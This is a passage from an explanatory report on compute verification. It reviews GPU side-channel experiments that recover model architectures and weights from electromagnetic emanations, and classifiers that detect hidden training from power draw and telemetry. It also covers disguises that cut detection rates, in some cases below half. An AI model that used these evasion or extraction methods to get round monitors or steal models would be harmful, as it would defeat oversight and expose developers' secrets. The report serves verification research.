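1 − (1 − α²/2)^m,

which exceeds one half at 600 points. At 100 million readings a second, 600 points cover six microseconds. For a recording of 1,400 points, the length that Whitnall and Oswald used in one example, the formula gives 83%. The method's inventors had implied a much stricter threshold, about 0.00001, which keeps the figure close to zero even for millions of points.

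The test could also pass a device that leaked. Whitnall and Oswald attacked three real devices and found that a gap of only about 0.04 standard deviations could be enough to reveal part of a key. To detect such a gap in a single test, with both kinds of error at 5%, a laboratory needs

4 × (1.96 + 1.645)² / 0.04² ≈ 32,500 recordings.

The standard specified 10,000 recordings for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Detecting a gap of 0.001 would take nearly 52 million recordings, and even the level 4 test had less than a 4% chance of finding it. This matters in practice because researchers have successfully attacked masked hardware with up to 500 million recordings. The test also compared only averages, so it could completely miss leaks from some masked designs.

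The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) has updated test methods and a new introduction that describes their limits. The method can provide only low to medium assurance because the laboratory treats the device as a closed box. The required tests cover only the simplest class of statistical attack, and attackers with more resources may still break a device that has passed.

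Kocher had raised a similar concern in 2005, arguing that a test can prove a device insecure but can never conclusively prove it secure. He also said that some vendors chose weaker laboratories because they were cheaper and passed more products. Even so, most of the products that his own company tested as black boxes failed.

### Enclosures and shielding

Tamper-resistant enclosures are hard to open, tamper-evident ones show that someone has opened them, and some devices erase their keys when the case is opened. None of these protections prevents or reveals measurements taken from outside the device. Kocher notes that power analysis leaves no physical evidence of tampering. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* accordingly lists physical security and non-invasive security as separate areas.

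Unlike tamper protection, shielding weakens the signal and works whether or not anybody is listening. The two are easy to confuse because one metal box can provide both, but a strong lock does not reduce the magnetic field around a cable, and someone with a screwdriver may be able to remove a good shield. Similarly, if AI chips had built-in verification functions, as some have proposed, a sealed case could protect those functions from the operator without hiding the chips' power draw.

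### When the observed party is the suspect

Cryptographers design these measures to protect the party under observation, such as a cipher clerk or a bank customer, from an enemy or a thief. In compute verification, the operator under observation is also under suspicion, and the listener is an inspector whom an agreement entitles to check. A filter that stops a spy from reading messages could also stop the inspector from recognising a training run. Finding such a filter wouldn't prove bad faith, since operators have keys and trade secrets to protect.

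Splitting secrets into random parts conceals the values in a calculation but leaves the sequence of steps recognisable, so it might do little to hinder an inspector who only wants to know what kind of program is running. Shielding, filtering, balancing and added noise would hinder an inspector more, because they weaken or obscure the signal itself. An operator could introduce any of them without the verifier's cooperation, unless an agreement forbade it. Changing keys, the measure that Kocher and colleagues rate highest, has no obvious counterpart, because an operator can't replace the fact that a training run took place in the way that a card can replace a partly exposed key with another random number.

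Scale also favours the inspector to some extent. The cipher circuit in a smart card is small, so evening out its power draw takes little energy. It would take much more in a training cluster, where most of the machinery does the work a dishonest operator would want to hide. A shielded hall can contain radio fields, but it must still draw electricity and release heat.

Training also repeats the same cycle, so an inspector can average many measurements. Suppose that a detector needed 100 training cycles to recognise a run, at one cycle a second, and that noise then cut the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 100. By the k² rule, the detector would need 10,000 times as many cycles. That is a million cycles, or about twelve days, which is short compared with a three-month run. These figures are illustrative, and the rule assumes random noise and a regular cycle. It does not account for an operator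 who makes forbidden work resemble permitted work.

Kocher's point about testing means that an operator who suppresses emanations can never be sure of having removed every trace. It also means that an inspector can't rule out activity just because the instruments pick up nothing.

Heavy protection can attract attention. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, even though teletypewriters caused less interference to begin with. The NSA article mentions this among the clues that the Soviets knew about emanations. An inspector might likewise wonder why one data centre had much weaker emanations than others with the same chips, but would still have to find out whether the operator was hiding a training run or only protecting its customers.

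## Laboratory experiments: what GPU emanations reveal about a model

A GPU's emanations can reveal the architecture of the AI model it runs, meaning the types, order and sizes of its layers. They can also reveal the model's weights, which are the parameters that training sets, and signs of activity, such as how much text the model is producing. Researchers have recovered architectures fairly accurately from several metres away, but to recover weights they have needed a probe very close to the chip. From further away, they have only identified or narrowed down single weights, under favourable assumptions. In these experiments, the model ran normally and nobody tried to hide it.

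### A three-dollar sensor on a power cable

A GPU runs a neural network as a sequence of steps. One step might be a convolution, which slides small filters across an image, and the next might apply a simple function to the result. The GPU finishes each step before starting the next and idles very briefly in between. During each pause, the current in its power cable drops, which weakens the magnetic field around the cable.

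Maia, Xiao and colleagues used this effect in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) to reconstruct networks with a three-dollar sensor placed within a few millimetres of the cable. The signal between two pauses depends on the type and size of the step but hardly on the values the chip is multiplying, so the method can recover a network's architecture but not its weights.

On an Nvidia Titan V, their classifier assigned 96.8% of readings to the right type of step. This somewhat overstates how well it could tell steps apart, because always answering "convolution" would have been right about 75% of the time. The classifier did much worse on rare, short steps. When it reported average pooling, a step that shrinks an image, it was right only 37% of the time.

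In a harder test, Maia and colleagues reconstructed whole networks. They got every step right for 40 of 64 networks, and on average a reconstruction needed about 12 corrections per 100 steps. Their estimates of the convolutional layers' settings, such as filter size, were 96–97% accurate. They then trained seven reconstructed image classifiers on the originals' training data, which a thief would also have to obtain, and the copies performed about as well as the originals.

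The method works best if the classifier has been trained on the same model of GPU as the target. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 was 94.5% accurate on another in a different computer. When the classifier had no examples from the target's model of GPU, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%. Accuracy also fell below 50% once unrelated programs took up 45–50% of the GPU.

These experiments all concerned inference. Maia and colleagues suggest that recovery might be more accurate during a training run, which repeats the forward pass many times, but they did not test this.

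### Reading an architecture from across the room

The magnetic field of a cable fades within centimetres, but a GPU also emits radio waves, from parts such as its memory clock and voltage regulators, that travel much further. Their strength varies with the chip's activity, especially its use of memory, much as the strength of an AM radio signal varies with the sound it carries.

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a February 2026 conference paper, Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up these waves with equipment small enough to hide in a backpack. They tested their system, ModelSpy, on five consumer GPUs in Nvidia's RTX 3060 to 4060 Ti range, using 260 architectures that were all new to it. At one metre, it assigned 97.6% of readings to the right type of layer and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right, from recordings averaging 0.12 seconds. Its reconstructions needed about 14 corrections per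 100 steps.

Further tests on a single model, the RTX 3060 Ti, and on transfer between cards show how far accuracy depends on conditions:

| Condition | Layer types correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Trained on one generation of cards, tested on another | 70.5% | 67.7% |
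| Trained on the PyTorch software library, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

At seven metres, accuracy in identifying layer types fell to 42.3%. A preliminary test with a larger antenna worked from more than ten metres. The results in the last two rows of the table would be a bigger problem for a spy than for an inspector, because an agreement could require the operator to declare its chips and software.

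Most of the test networks were image classifiers or other fairly small models. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model, with about 9 corrections per 100 steps. They could also see repeating layers in recordings of newer language models such as Llama, but reported no accuracy for these.

### Why weights are harder

Recovering weights requires the statistical approach that Kocher and colleagues used on smart cards, except that the attacker guesses a weight instead of part of a key. A finished model uses the same weights for every input, so it is exposed to this attack in the same way as a card that never changes its key.

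*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from real-world convolutional networks running on Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for use outside data centres, but needed millions of recordings. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to roughly 100,000–300,000 on a newer Jetson. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and the threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. Predictions of the group's combined power draw matched the recordings much more clearly than predictions for one thread.

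The experimenters recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, while Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, has about a billion weights. They also had advantages that an outsider would usually lack. Their probe sat directly above a bare chip, and they chose inputs that made each result depend on a single weight.

Horvath and colleagues then placed an antenna at a distance from an RTX 4090 running Llama. An observer could easily count the tokens (words or parts of words) the model generated, because each showed up as a separate block in the signal. Weights were harder to recover. The team assumed that an attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. They made two million recordings from a metre away, through glass, and ranked the candidates. In tests on three different weights, the true value ranked first, fifth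 and twelfth.

Even twelfth place is informative. An attacker who kept the top 12 candidates would have gained

log₂(5106/12) ≈ 8.7 bits

out of the 12.3 needed to identify the weight. But this was one weight at a time, with seven others given, and Horvath and colleagues conclude that exploiting the leak at a distance is not yet practical. They are more concerned about companies that adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, since a thief would need only those.

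Attackers may also want the private text of a model's users. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, a paper from October 2026, aims to recover the user's prompt and the model's output by targeting the large multiplication at the end of each step, from which a language model chooses its next token. The work concerns models that run on local devices, but a data centre's customers would have the same reason to worry.

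### The same physics as a burglar alarm

Computer owners can also use these leaks defensively. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2015 programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, as an early example. A more recent one, *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023), detects cryptojacking, in which an intruder secretly uses someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder who controls the machine can disable its security software and falsify its power readings, so *MagTracer* uses a magnetic sensor attached to the outside of the computer's case, where malware cannot reach it.

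Mining repeats one short calculation in large batches, and each batch produces a pulse in the magnetic field. A GTX 1080 Ti handles about 22,400 of these calculations at once and 33 million a second, so the pulses should arrive

33,000,000 / 22,400 ≈ 1,473 times a second.

Predictions of this kind were off by an average of 4.5% across 14 GPU models. The system detected 98.6% of mining recordings, each about a second long. It could also distinguish mining from other heavy use, since its false-alarm rate stayed below 0.7% on every GPU model even though 36 of the 80 legitimate programs kept the GPU more than 99% busy.

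The results were weaker on unfamiliar hardware. A detector trained on one model of card caught 83.3% of mining on the others, and only 49% on the card where it did worst. One of the disguises that Xiao and colleagues tried reduced detection to 70.6%. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.31%, which at one recording a second comes to about 11 false alarms an hour for each GPU, unless the owner waits for several alarms in a row before responding.

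MagTracer is encouraging for verification because its sensor does not rely on anything the monitored computer reports. But mining is easy to detect because its rhythm follows from the chip's specifications and the mining algorithm, while the rhythm of a training run depends on the model, the batch size and the number of chips. MagTracer's designers also assumed a remote intruder who could not touch the sensor, whereas an operator under inspection controls the building. How well sensors can tell training from inference is a separate question.

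### One chip among thousands

Nearly all of these results come from one GPU at a time, usually in a desktop computer. They carry over to a data centre only if a sensor can separate one chip from its neighbours, which depends mainly on distance. The magnetic field around a long straight wire is

B = μ₀I / (2πr),

where I is the current, r the distance and μ₀ a constant. A sensor 5 millimetres from a cable therefore receives a field 100 times as strong as it would from an equal current half a metre away.

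Using nearby sensors, Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a workstation with several, provided the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Xiao and colleagues' MagTracer detected 97.4% of cryptocurrency mining, without false alarms, in a room with more than 30 servers. But its range through a metal case was only about 24 centimetres, and they envisage a sensor on each server.

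An antenna a few metres from a row of racks would pick up signals from many chips at similar strength. If 1,000 identical GPUs were running unrelated jobs, their signals would combine like random noise, and the other 999 together would be about √999 ≈ 32 times as strong as the one of interest. An observer would need roughly 1,000 times as many recordings to get the same result by averaging, and would have to know which recordings showed the same calculation. If all the chips were working on one training job, their common rhythm would stand out more clearly, but the details of each chip's work would probably still be hard to separate.

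None of these studies tested such a hall. In the ModelSpy experiments, one Wi-Fi access point reduced accuracy by almost nine percentage points. A large model also runs on many GPUs, and each may handle only some of its layers. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals, but leave this for future work. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the radio leak they measured. Metal does much less to block the slower-changing magnetic fields from power cables. A metal case shortened MagTracer's range by only about 4 centimetres compared with a plastic one.

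Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, add that most work of this kind took place under cooperative conditions. A verifier can't assume the same accuracy against an operator who is trying to mislead the sensor. But an honest operator who doesn't disguise its declared work is in much the same position as the subjects of these experiments, so the results are a better guide to the risk to its trade secrets.

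### What an inspector could take away

An observer who can put a sensor beside each chip is best placed to learn a model's secrets. A spy in the corridor usually cannot do this, but an agreement might give an inspector the right to.

How much the inspector could learn depends largely on how often the sensor takes a reading. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but they could identify the type of work almost as well using only one in 256 of them. That is about 39,000 a second, not far below the 47,000 from which Maia and colleagues reconstructed architectures. At lower rates the shortest steps become difficult to capture, but the longer ones should remain visible. An agreement therefore could not protect an architecture just by slowing the sensor to the rate that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs.

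A meter on the building's power input is much less of a threat to the model's secrecy. At ten readings a second, it would take about one reading during a typical ModelSpy recording of a complete inference. Larger models take longer to run, but the meter would still blur their layers together. The inspector would also learn much less from it about whether the work matched the declaration.

The sensitivity of the information also varies by developer. Developers who publish a model's architecture and weights have little to hide except their customers' data and perhaps their training methods. A company that keeps its designs secret has more to lose, particularly if the inspectors come from a rival country.

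One possible safeguard is to keep the recordings from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues expect that analysing sensor data would probably require separate, trusted clusters. If both sides trusted such a cluster, it could report only whether the signals matched the declared work. An agreement could also restrict what the verifier may record.

The operator could not confirm from its own machines that the inspector had respected these limits. It would know a sensor was present, but any extraction would happen later, on someone else's computer. Maia and colleagues think methods for detecting a listener do not apply to their technique, and they note that a network application's logs lack the details an auditor would need to establish misuse.

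Old recordings can also reveal more as methods improve. Xiao and colleagues retrained the earlier power-cable method on their own radio recordings. It identified layer types with 87.1% accuracy, and its reconstructions needed about 49 corrections per 100 steps. On the same recordings, ModelSpy's method reached 97.6% accuracy and needed 14 corrections per 100 steps. An operator might therefore agree to a recording that looks harmless by current standards and find a few years later that it exposed the model's design.

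## Laboratory experiments: telling training from inference by power draw

A verifier needs far less information to tell whether a GPU is training a model than a spy needs to learn the model's design. In 2026, two teams tested whether a classifier could detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe, while Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips themselves. Both teams fitted their classifiers to labelled examples, then disguised training to see whether the classifiers would miss it.

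### Earlier work on supercomputers

Recognising programs by their power draw is an older idea. For *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*, Nazor, Hsu and colleagues (2014) made 255 power recordings of 13 supercomputer programs on four kinds of hardware. They found that a short summary could accurately describe a program's power pattern, and hoped to save energy through better scheduling.

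Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, wanted to detect misuse, such as the cryptocurrency mining discovered on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer in 2014. They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 machines and recorded the current 120 times a second. Their classifier identified three of the ten test programs without error, but it recognised only 3% of the samples from another, which it often confused with two similar programs.

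Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the experiment on a different machine with meters at the wall socket. They reported a macro-F1 score, as the GPU studies also do. For each class, precision P is the share of the classifier's reports of that class that are correct, recall R is the share of the class that it finds, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

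Macro-F1 is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier from Köhler's team scored 0.98 on one version of the test programs and 0.85 on another.

More recent work covers AI programs too. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) accompanied the release of labelled monitoring logs, mostly from AI jobs. *Minos* (2026) groups GPU programs by how often and how far their power draw exceeds the chip's rated limit, to help manage power. Copos and Peisert left deliberate disguise out of their study, and people who manage power have little reason to consider it, but a verifier has to.

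### A coil around one GPU's cable

Gargiulo and Kulp took recordings from a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. The coil enclosed all the positive wires in the card's auxiliary power cable, so it responded to their combined current. Kimpson, who later used a similar set-up, points out that a coil in this position misses the current the card draws through its motherboard slot.

Seventeen open language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, ran on the card. Each did inference and three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters of an existing model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set. In gradient accumulation, the chip processes several batches before each update. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, from sorting and Fourier transforms to an idle chip. With ten recordings of each, the total was

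(17 × 4 + 25) × 10 = 930.

Each recording lasts five seconds, and every training recording contains at least one complete parameter update, which makes training easier to tell from inference. In a larger training run with slower steps, a verifier who recorded five seconds at random might miss the update altogether.

The classifier uses two random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. The first separates AI work from other work, and the second sorts the AI work into training and inference. The classifier works from 30 numbers calculated from each recording. Of these, 22 describe how the signal's power divides among frequencies, and eight describe how the signal rises and falls over time. None depends on the signal's overall strength, so the classifier can't treat a high current as a sign of training.

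To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, fitted the classifier to four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The classifier sorted 97% of recordings correctly, making about 30 mistakes in 930. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The macro-F1 score was 0.955.

The quiet parameter update best distinguished training from inference. Its signal is more concentrated at low frequencies than those of the passes before and after it, and the phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

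For each model, training and inference used the same batch size, so the recordings differ only in the task. However, the inference consisted only of reading prompts and did not include generating text, which a chatbot also does and which loads the chip differently.

Kimpson's later experiment partly fills this gap. Kimpson used the same method to fit a classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, then applied it to new recordings of a much smaller model on an H200. It correctly identified all of the undisguised training and mislabelled 2.4% of the prompt reading as training, but none of the text generation, so the main result seems to hold for text generation too. On the original recordings, however, Kimpson's version was only 91% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.891. Kimpson used a lower sampling rate, 200,000 readings a second, but that probably doesn't fully explain the lower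 accuracy, since Gargiulo and Kulp still reached 95% at about 150,000.

### Telemetry from nine types of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari read nine values from the chips' own telemetry once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Reading these values does not noticeably slow the chip.

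They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre model. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Some used up to eight GPUs at once and trained models with as many as 70 billion parameters, so the collection is much more varied than Gargiulo and Kulp's.

Their main classifier is also a random forest and uses 166 numbers calculated from 30 seconds of readings. It was 98.2% accurate at telling training from everything else. It flagged 98.9% of training and mistakenly flagged 3.06% of other work. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference.

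A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would be a serious problem at a site that does little training. Suppose that 1% of 30-second windows contain training. Out of 10,000 windows, the classifier would correctly flag 99 of the 100 that contain training, but it would also flag

0.0306 × 9,900 ≈ 303

of the others. Only about a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. In the experiment, 97% of them were, because more than half of the windows contained training. A verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

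To tell training from other work, a classifier needs to know how the chip's work changes over time as well as how hard the chip is working. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range typical of training.

### New chips and new programs

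To test whether a classifier works on unfamiliar chips, Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each type. It was 100% accurate on eight of the types and over 99% accurate on the B200.

Classifiers fitted to a single type of GPU did much worse on others. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they were fitted to one data-centre GPU and tested on another, but it often fell below 50%, worse than chance, when they were fitted to a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre one. A verifier could address this by collecting examples from many types of data-centre chip in its own laboratory.

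The figures are near-perfect partly because many of the same programs ran on several types of GPU, so the classifier had to recognise familiar programs on an unfamiliar chip. When Rahman and Tajdari instead left out one undisguised program at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%.

Another study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, provides some evidence that training different language models produces a common power pattern. It used power telemetry from one GPU, and its only reference examples were training runs of Llama models. Training runs of Qwen, a different model family, were close to these examples. Inference and the training of an image classifier were further away. Training runs of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.

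Gargiulo and Kulp used only one H200, so their results provide no direct evidence about other types of GPU. Neither team tested chips from AMD, Google or Huawei. An agreement that included China would probably have to cover Huawei's chips, and a verifier would need new examples for them.

### Detection rates under disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They compared classifiers that had learned from different sets of examples:

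| Training recorded | No disguised examples | Examples of the other three disguises | Examples of all four disguises, from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Hardest disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The figures are detection rates, given as 95% intervals that reflect differences among the 17 models. The middle column matters most to a verifier, who can collect examples of known disguises but has to expect a new one. In that column's test, the classifier caught nearly all training under three of the disguises, but possibly less than half under the fourth.

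The extra rule looks for a single brief dip of the kind that a parameter update causes. The classifier summarises the whole five seconds, so one short event hardly changes its numbers. The rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it to catch this disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar one. They chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on one set of recordings, but it did add some on recordings they had kept aside.

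Disguise slowed training considerably. In tests on four models, the disguises cut the number of training tokens processed per second by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with full fine-tuning. If disguise reduces the speed by a fraction p, the same amount of training takes

1 / (1 − p)

times as long. A 100-day run would therefore last between 139 and 326 days, unless the operator used more chips. These costs are higher than the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart had imagined a state accepting. For the hardest disguise the cost ranged from 33.8% to 69.3%, and that disguise also restricts how much of the model the operator can change. It would probably be more useful for adapting a finished model than for building a new one.

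Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises to defeat the current classifier, then improved the classifier with examples of them. Once it had examples of a disguise, it detected all further training under that disguise. Without examples, it detected 92.2% on average, or 95.2% excluding two disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give 98.2% as the average against unfamiliar disguises. That figure comes from tests on nearly the whole collection, in which the classifier had examples of the disguises.

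Average detection rates can mislead, because an operator would choose the most effective disguise. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, five of the 20 families brought detection below 90%. The lowest rate was 42.6%, for one of the two families designed with knowledge of the classifier, and the next lowest was 59.1%. The previous round's classifier, which had no examples of those two families, had detected as little as 6% of training in some cases.

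Rahman and Tajdari describe an operator with inside knowledge of the classifier as a disaster scenario, comparable to infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A post on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, objects that rival states would insist on inspecting any detector used against them, so the operator would know how it worked without stealing anything. This seems right for an international agreement, and it makes the 42.6% figure a more realistic guide than the 92.2% average. The post proposes publishing the method but keeping the schedule of measurements secret.

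Detection worked better when training was spread over several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari tried four ways of disguising such training and detected at least 99.6% of it in every case, even without earlier examples of the disguise. The data traffic between the chips gives the operator more to hide. Multi-GPU training is also closer to the case a verifier cares about, because large training runs all use many GPUs. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one computer, and a run large enough to break a compute threshold would use thousands.

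Rahman and Tajdari argue from physics that disguising training must be expensive, though they did not measure how much each disguise slowed it. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as reading it. An operator can spread this work out but cannot avoid it. They conclude that disguise would be uneconomic for the largest models. Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements give this some support, but according to the LessWrong post, an operator with motives other than profit may be willing to pay more and wait longer.

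### Whether longer observation helps

All these rates are for observations lasting seconds, while a forbidden training run might last for months. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. At the rates in Rahman and Tajdari's study, a compliant GPU would cause about 4 alarms an hour, and one running the best-hidden training would cause about 51. If errors occurred at random, a verifier could easily tell the two apart by counting alarms.

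However, errors may not be random. Kimpson also fitted a second classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, including the disguised ones. On the new recordings, it detected all three hidden training runs it was tested on, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was reading prompts, which is a permitted activity. The first classifier, fitted without the disguised recordings, flagged few of those windows but missed one of the hidden runs completely. Watching for longer would not correct either mistake, because each classifier was consistently wrong about a particular program.

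A verifier could not know in advance which of the two classifiers to trust. Both depend on examples chosen before the verifier has seen the operator's actual work, a problem that a signature check avoids.

### Several slow signals or one fast one

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their probe's higher speed makes disguise substantially harder. Their detection rate of 48–88% for the hardest disguise is somewhat better than Rahman and Tajdari's 42.6% for a similar one, and they needed only five seconds of data. But the studies used different models, chips and versions of the disguise, so the comparison is rough.

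Slow power readings can miss short events. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), one of the standard power readings on Nvidia GPUs is an average over one second. Even if the chip drew no power during a 50-millisecond parameter update, this reading would fall by only 5%. Newer Nvidia software can also report power at a single instant, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) puts the refresh rate at about ten times a second, so a 50-millisecond dip could easily fall between two values. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) also found errors of roughly ±5% in Nvidia's readings, mainly because of variation in the resistors that measure the current.

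Telemetry partly makes up for this by including memory use and data traffic as well as power, and it costs almost nothing to collect from every chip in a building. But Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings on the chip or on their way to the verifier, which would require protected telemetry that current chips lack.

How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. One is a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company and hides training from it. The company controls the machines and can collect the readings itself, so a government that trusted the company could use telemetry fairly soon. The other is an operator who owns the hardware and hides training from an outside regulator. That operator could send the regulator false readings, and a better classifier would not help.

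An external probe is much harder to deceive, because the operator has to change the work the chip does. But somebody has to install and guard the probe, and the 30,000-chip run in the earlier example would need 30,000 coils. Fitting coils to only a sample of the cards would save money, but the operator could see which cards had them and run hidden work on the others.

A cheaper instrument can still detect power use that the GPU's telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a consumer smart plug, which took one reading a second, and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own during 49 programs. For undisguised programs, each extra watt that the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, so the telemetry tracked changes in power well. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, and the plug then measured 180–230 watts beyond what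 the GPU reported, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

A verifier could also use both kinds of measurement on the same chip. An operator who faked the telemetry would then have to make the reported power match the readings from the verifier's own instrument. Even a slow meter could expose a replayed recording whose power rose and fell at the wrong times.

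## Laboratory experiment: checking GPU current against declared work

A signature check tests whether a GPU's work departs from what was declared, so it doesn't need examples of AI training. In November 2026, Kimpson published an experiment that tested this idea with an off-chip sensor, after finding no earlier experiment that had done so.

### The proposal behind the experiment

Scher and Thiergart, who proposed the recorded baseline, imagined very specific signatures, such as inference with one compressed version of the Llama 3 70B model on a cluster of 128 H100 chips. The recordings would come from the operator's own chips and software, so the verifier would not need to transfer a classifier from one laboratory to another.

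Scher and Thiergart also expected the signal to depend little on the subject of the data. A chatbot should load the chip in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. If so, inspectors could record the program as it handled harmless data, and the operator could keep its customers' data private.

Baker and colleagues proposed a variant in which the verifier records the signatures on its own chips. The operator then cannot control the recordings, but they have to match what the operator's chips produce. A flaw that a manufacturer secretly built into the chips could also distort them. Kimpson tested the first version, recording and monitoring the same GPU.

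### Twenty-three hours of current

Kimpson used a set-up similar to that of Gargiulo and Kulp, with a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cable of an Nvidia H200. Every AI program on the chip used the same small language model, which had 168 million parameters. Kimpson made 62 recordings, lasting 23.4 hours in total.

The declaration covered three activities: generating text, reading prompts and idling. The other recordings contained ordinary training, training that Kimpson had hidden or disguised in five ways, and programs that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson divided the recordings by date:

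| Recordings | Hours | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Several days before the test day | 9.1 | Developing the method and fitting the model of declared work |
| Test day | 12.9 | Running the finished monitor |
| Day after the test day | 1.4 | Setting the alarm threshold |

Earlier experiments had used separate recordings of a few seconds to a minute. Kimpson used longer recordings to test the check as an inspector would use it, on a chip that does permitted work for hours and may switch to something else for a few seconds.

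### Scoring unfamiliar current

Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 numbers for each, adapted from the 30 that Gargiulo and Kulp had used.

The check learned what declared work looks like from 680 windows, or about 57 minutes, of text generation, prompt reading and idling. It uses an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data. The method picks one of the 25 numbers at random, splits the windows into two groups at a random value, and goes on splitting the groups. An ordinary window has many near neighbours, so it takes many cuts to separate it from the rest. An odd one comes apart from the others quickly. If a window takes h cuts on average over 500 such trees, its score is

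2^(−h/c),

where c is the average number of cuts for a random tree of the same size. A window that takes exactly c cuts scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the window gets easier to separate.

The verifier then has to choose a threshold above which a score is suspicious. Windows the model was trained on tend to score lower than new windows of the same work, so a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms. Kimpson instead used separate recordings of declared work, with 170 windows each of text generation and idling, and chose the threshold that 5% of these windows exceeded. The threshold was 0.629, the score of a window that separates after about two-thirds of c cuts. Nearly all of the 17 windows above it were idle.

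These recordings were made the day after the test. A real verifier would need them before monitoring began, and would have to hope that the chip's behaviour did not drift afterwards.

The monitor checks a new five-second window every second, so each window overlaps the next by four seconds. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and stops after five in a row fall below it.

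### What the check caught

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden in each of the five ways, although it had learned from no examples of prohibited training. On the test day, it mistakenly flagged two of the 340 text-generation windows (0.6%) and 0.1% of the idle windows. Both text-generation errors occurred in the first window of a recording, so the program's start-up probably caused them.

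Most of the hidden training came from the days when Kimpson developed the method. The test day is stronger evidence because Kimpson ran the finished monitor on it. That day's recordings contained 192 episodes of training hidden inside declared text generation, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

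In 47 of the 188 cases, an earlier alarm was still on when the episode began. A monitor whose alarm was always on would "detect" every episode, so Kimpson counted such an episode only if the monitor had flagged at most a fifth of the training-free windows between episodes in the same recording. All 47 met this condition. The median delay is calculated from the other 141 cases.

A verifier doesn't need to detect a forbidden run within three seconds if the run lasts for months. It matters more that the monitor caught even five-second episodes, because an operator might otherwise have split a long run into short pieces to avoid detection. However, Kimpson hid all 188 episodes using the same method, and the experiment provides only the window results for the other four methods.

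The result held across a range of settings. The monitor still found every episode when Kimpson varied the share of threshold windows that could exceed the threshold from 1% to 10%. It also found every episode under alarm rules ranging from two flagged windows in three to five in five. None of these changes caused more than two false alarms during text generation or four during idling.

### One false alarm, multiplied

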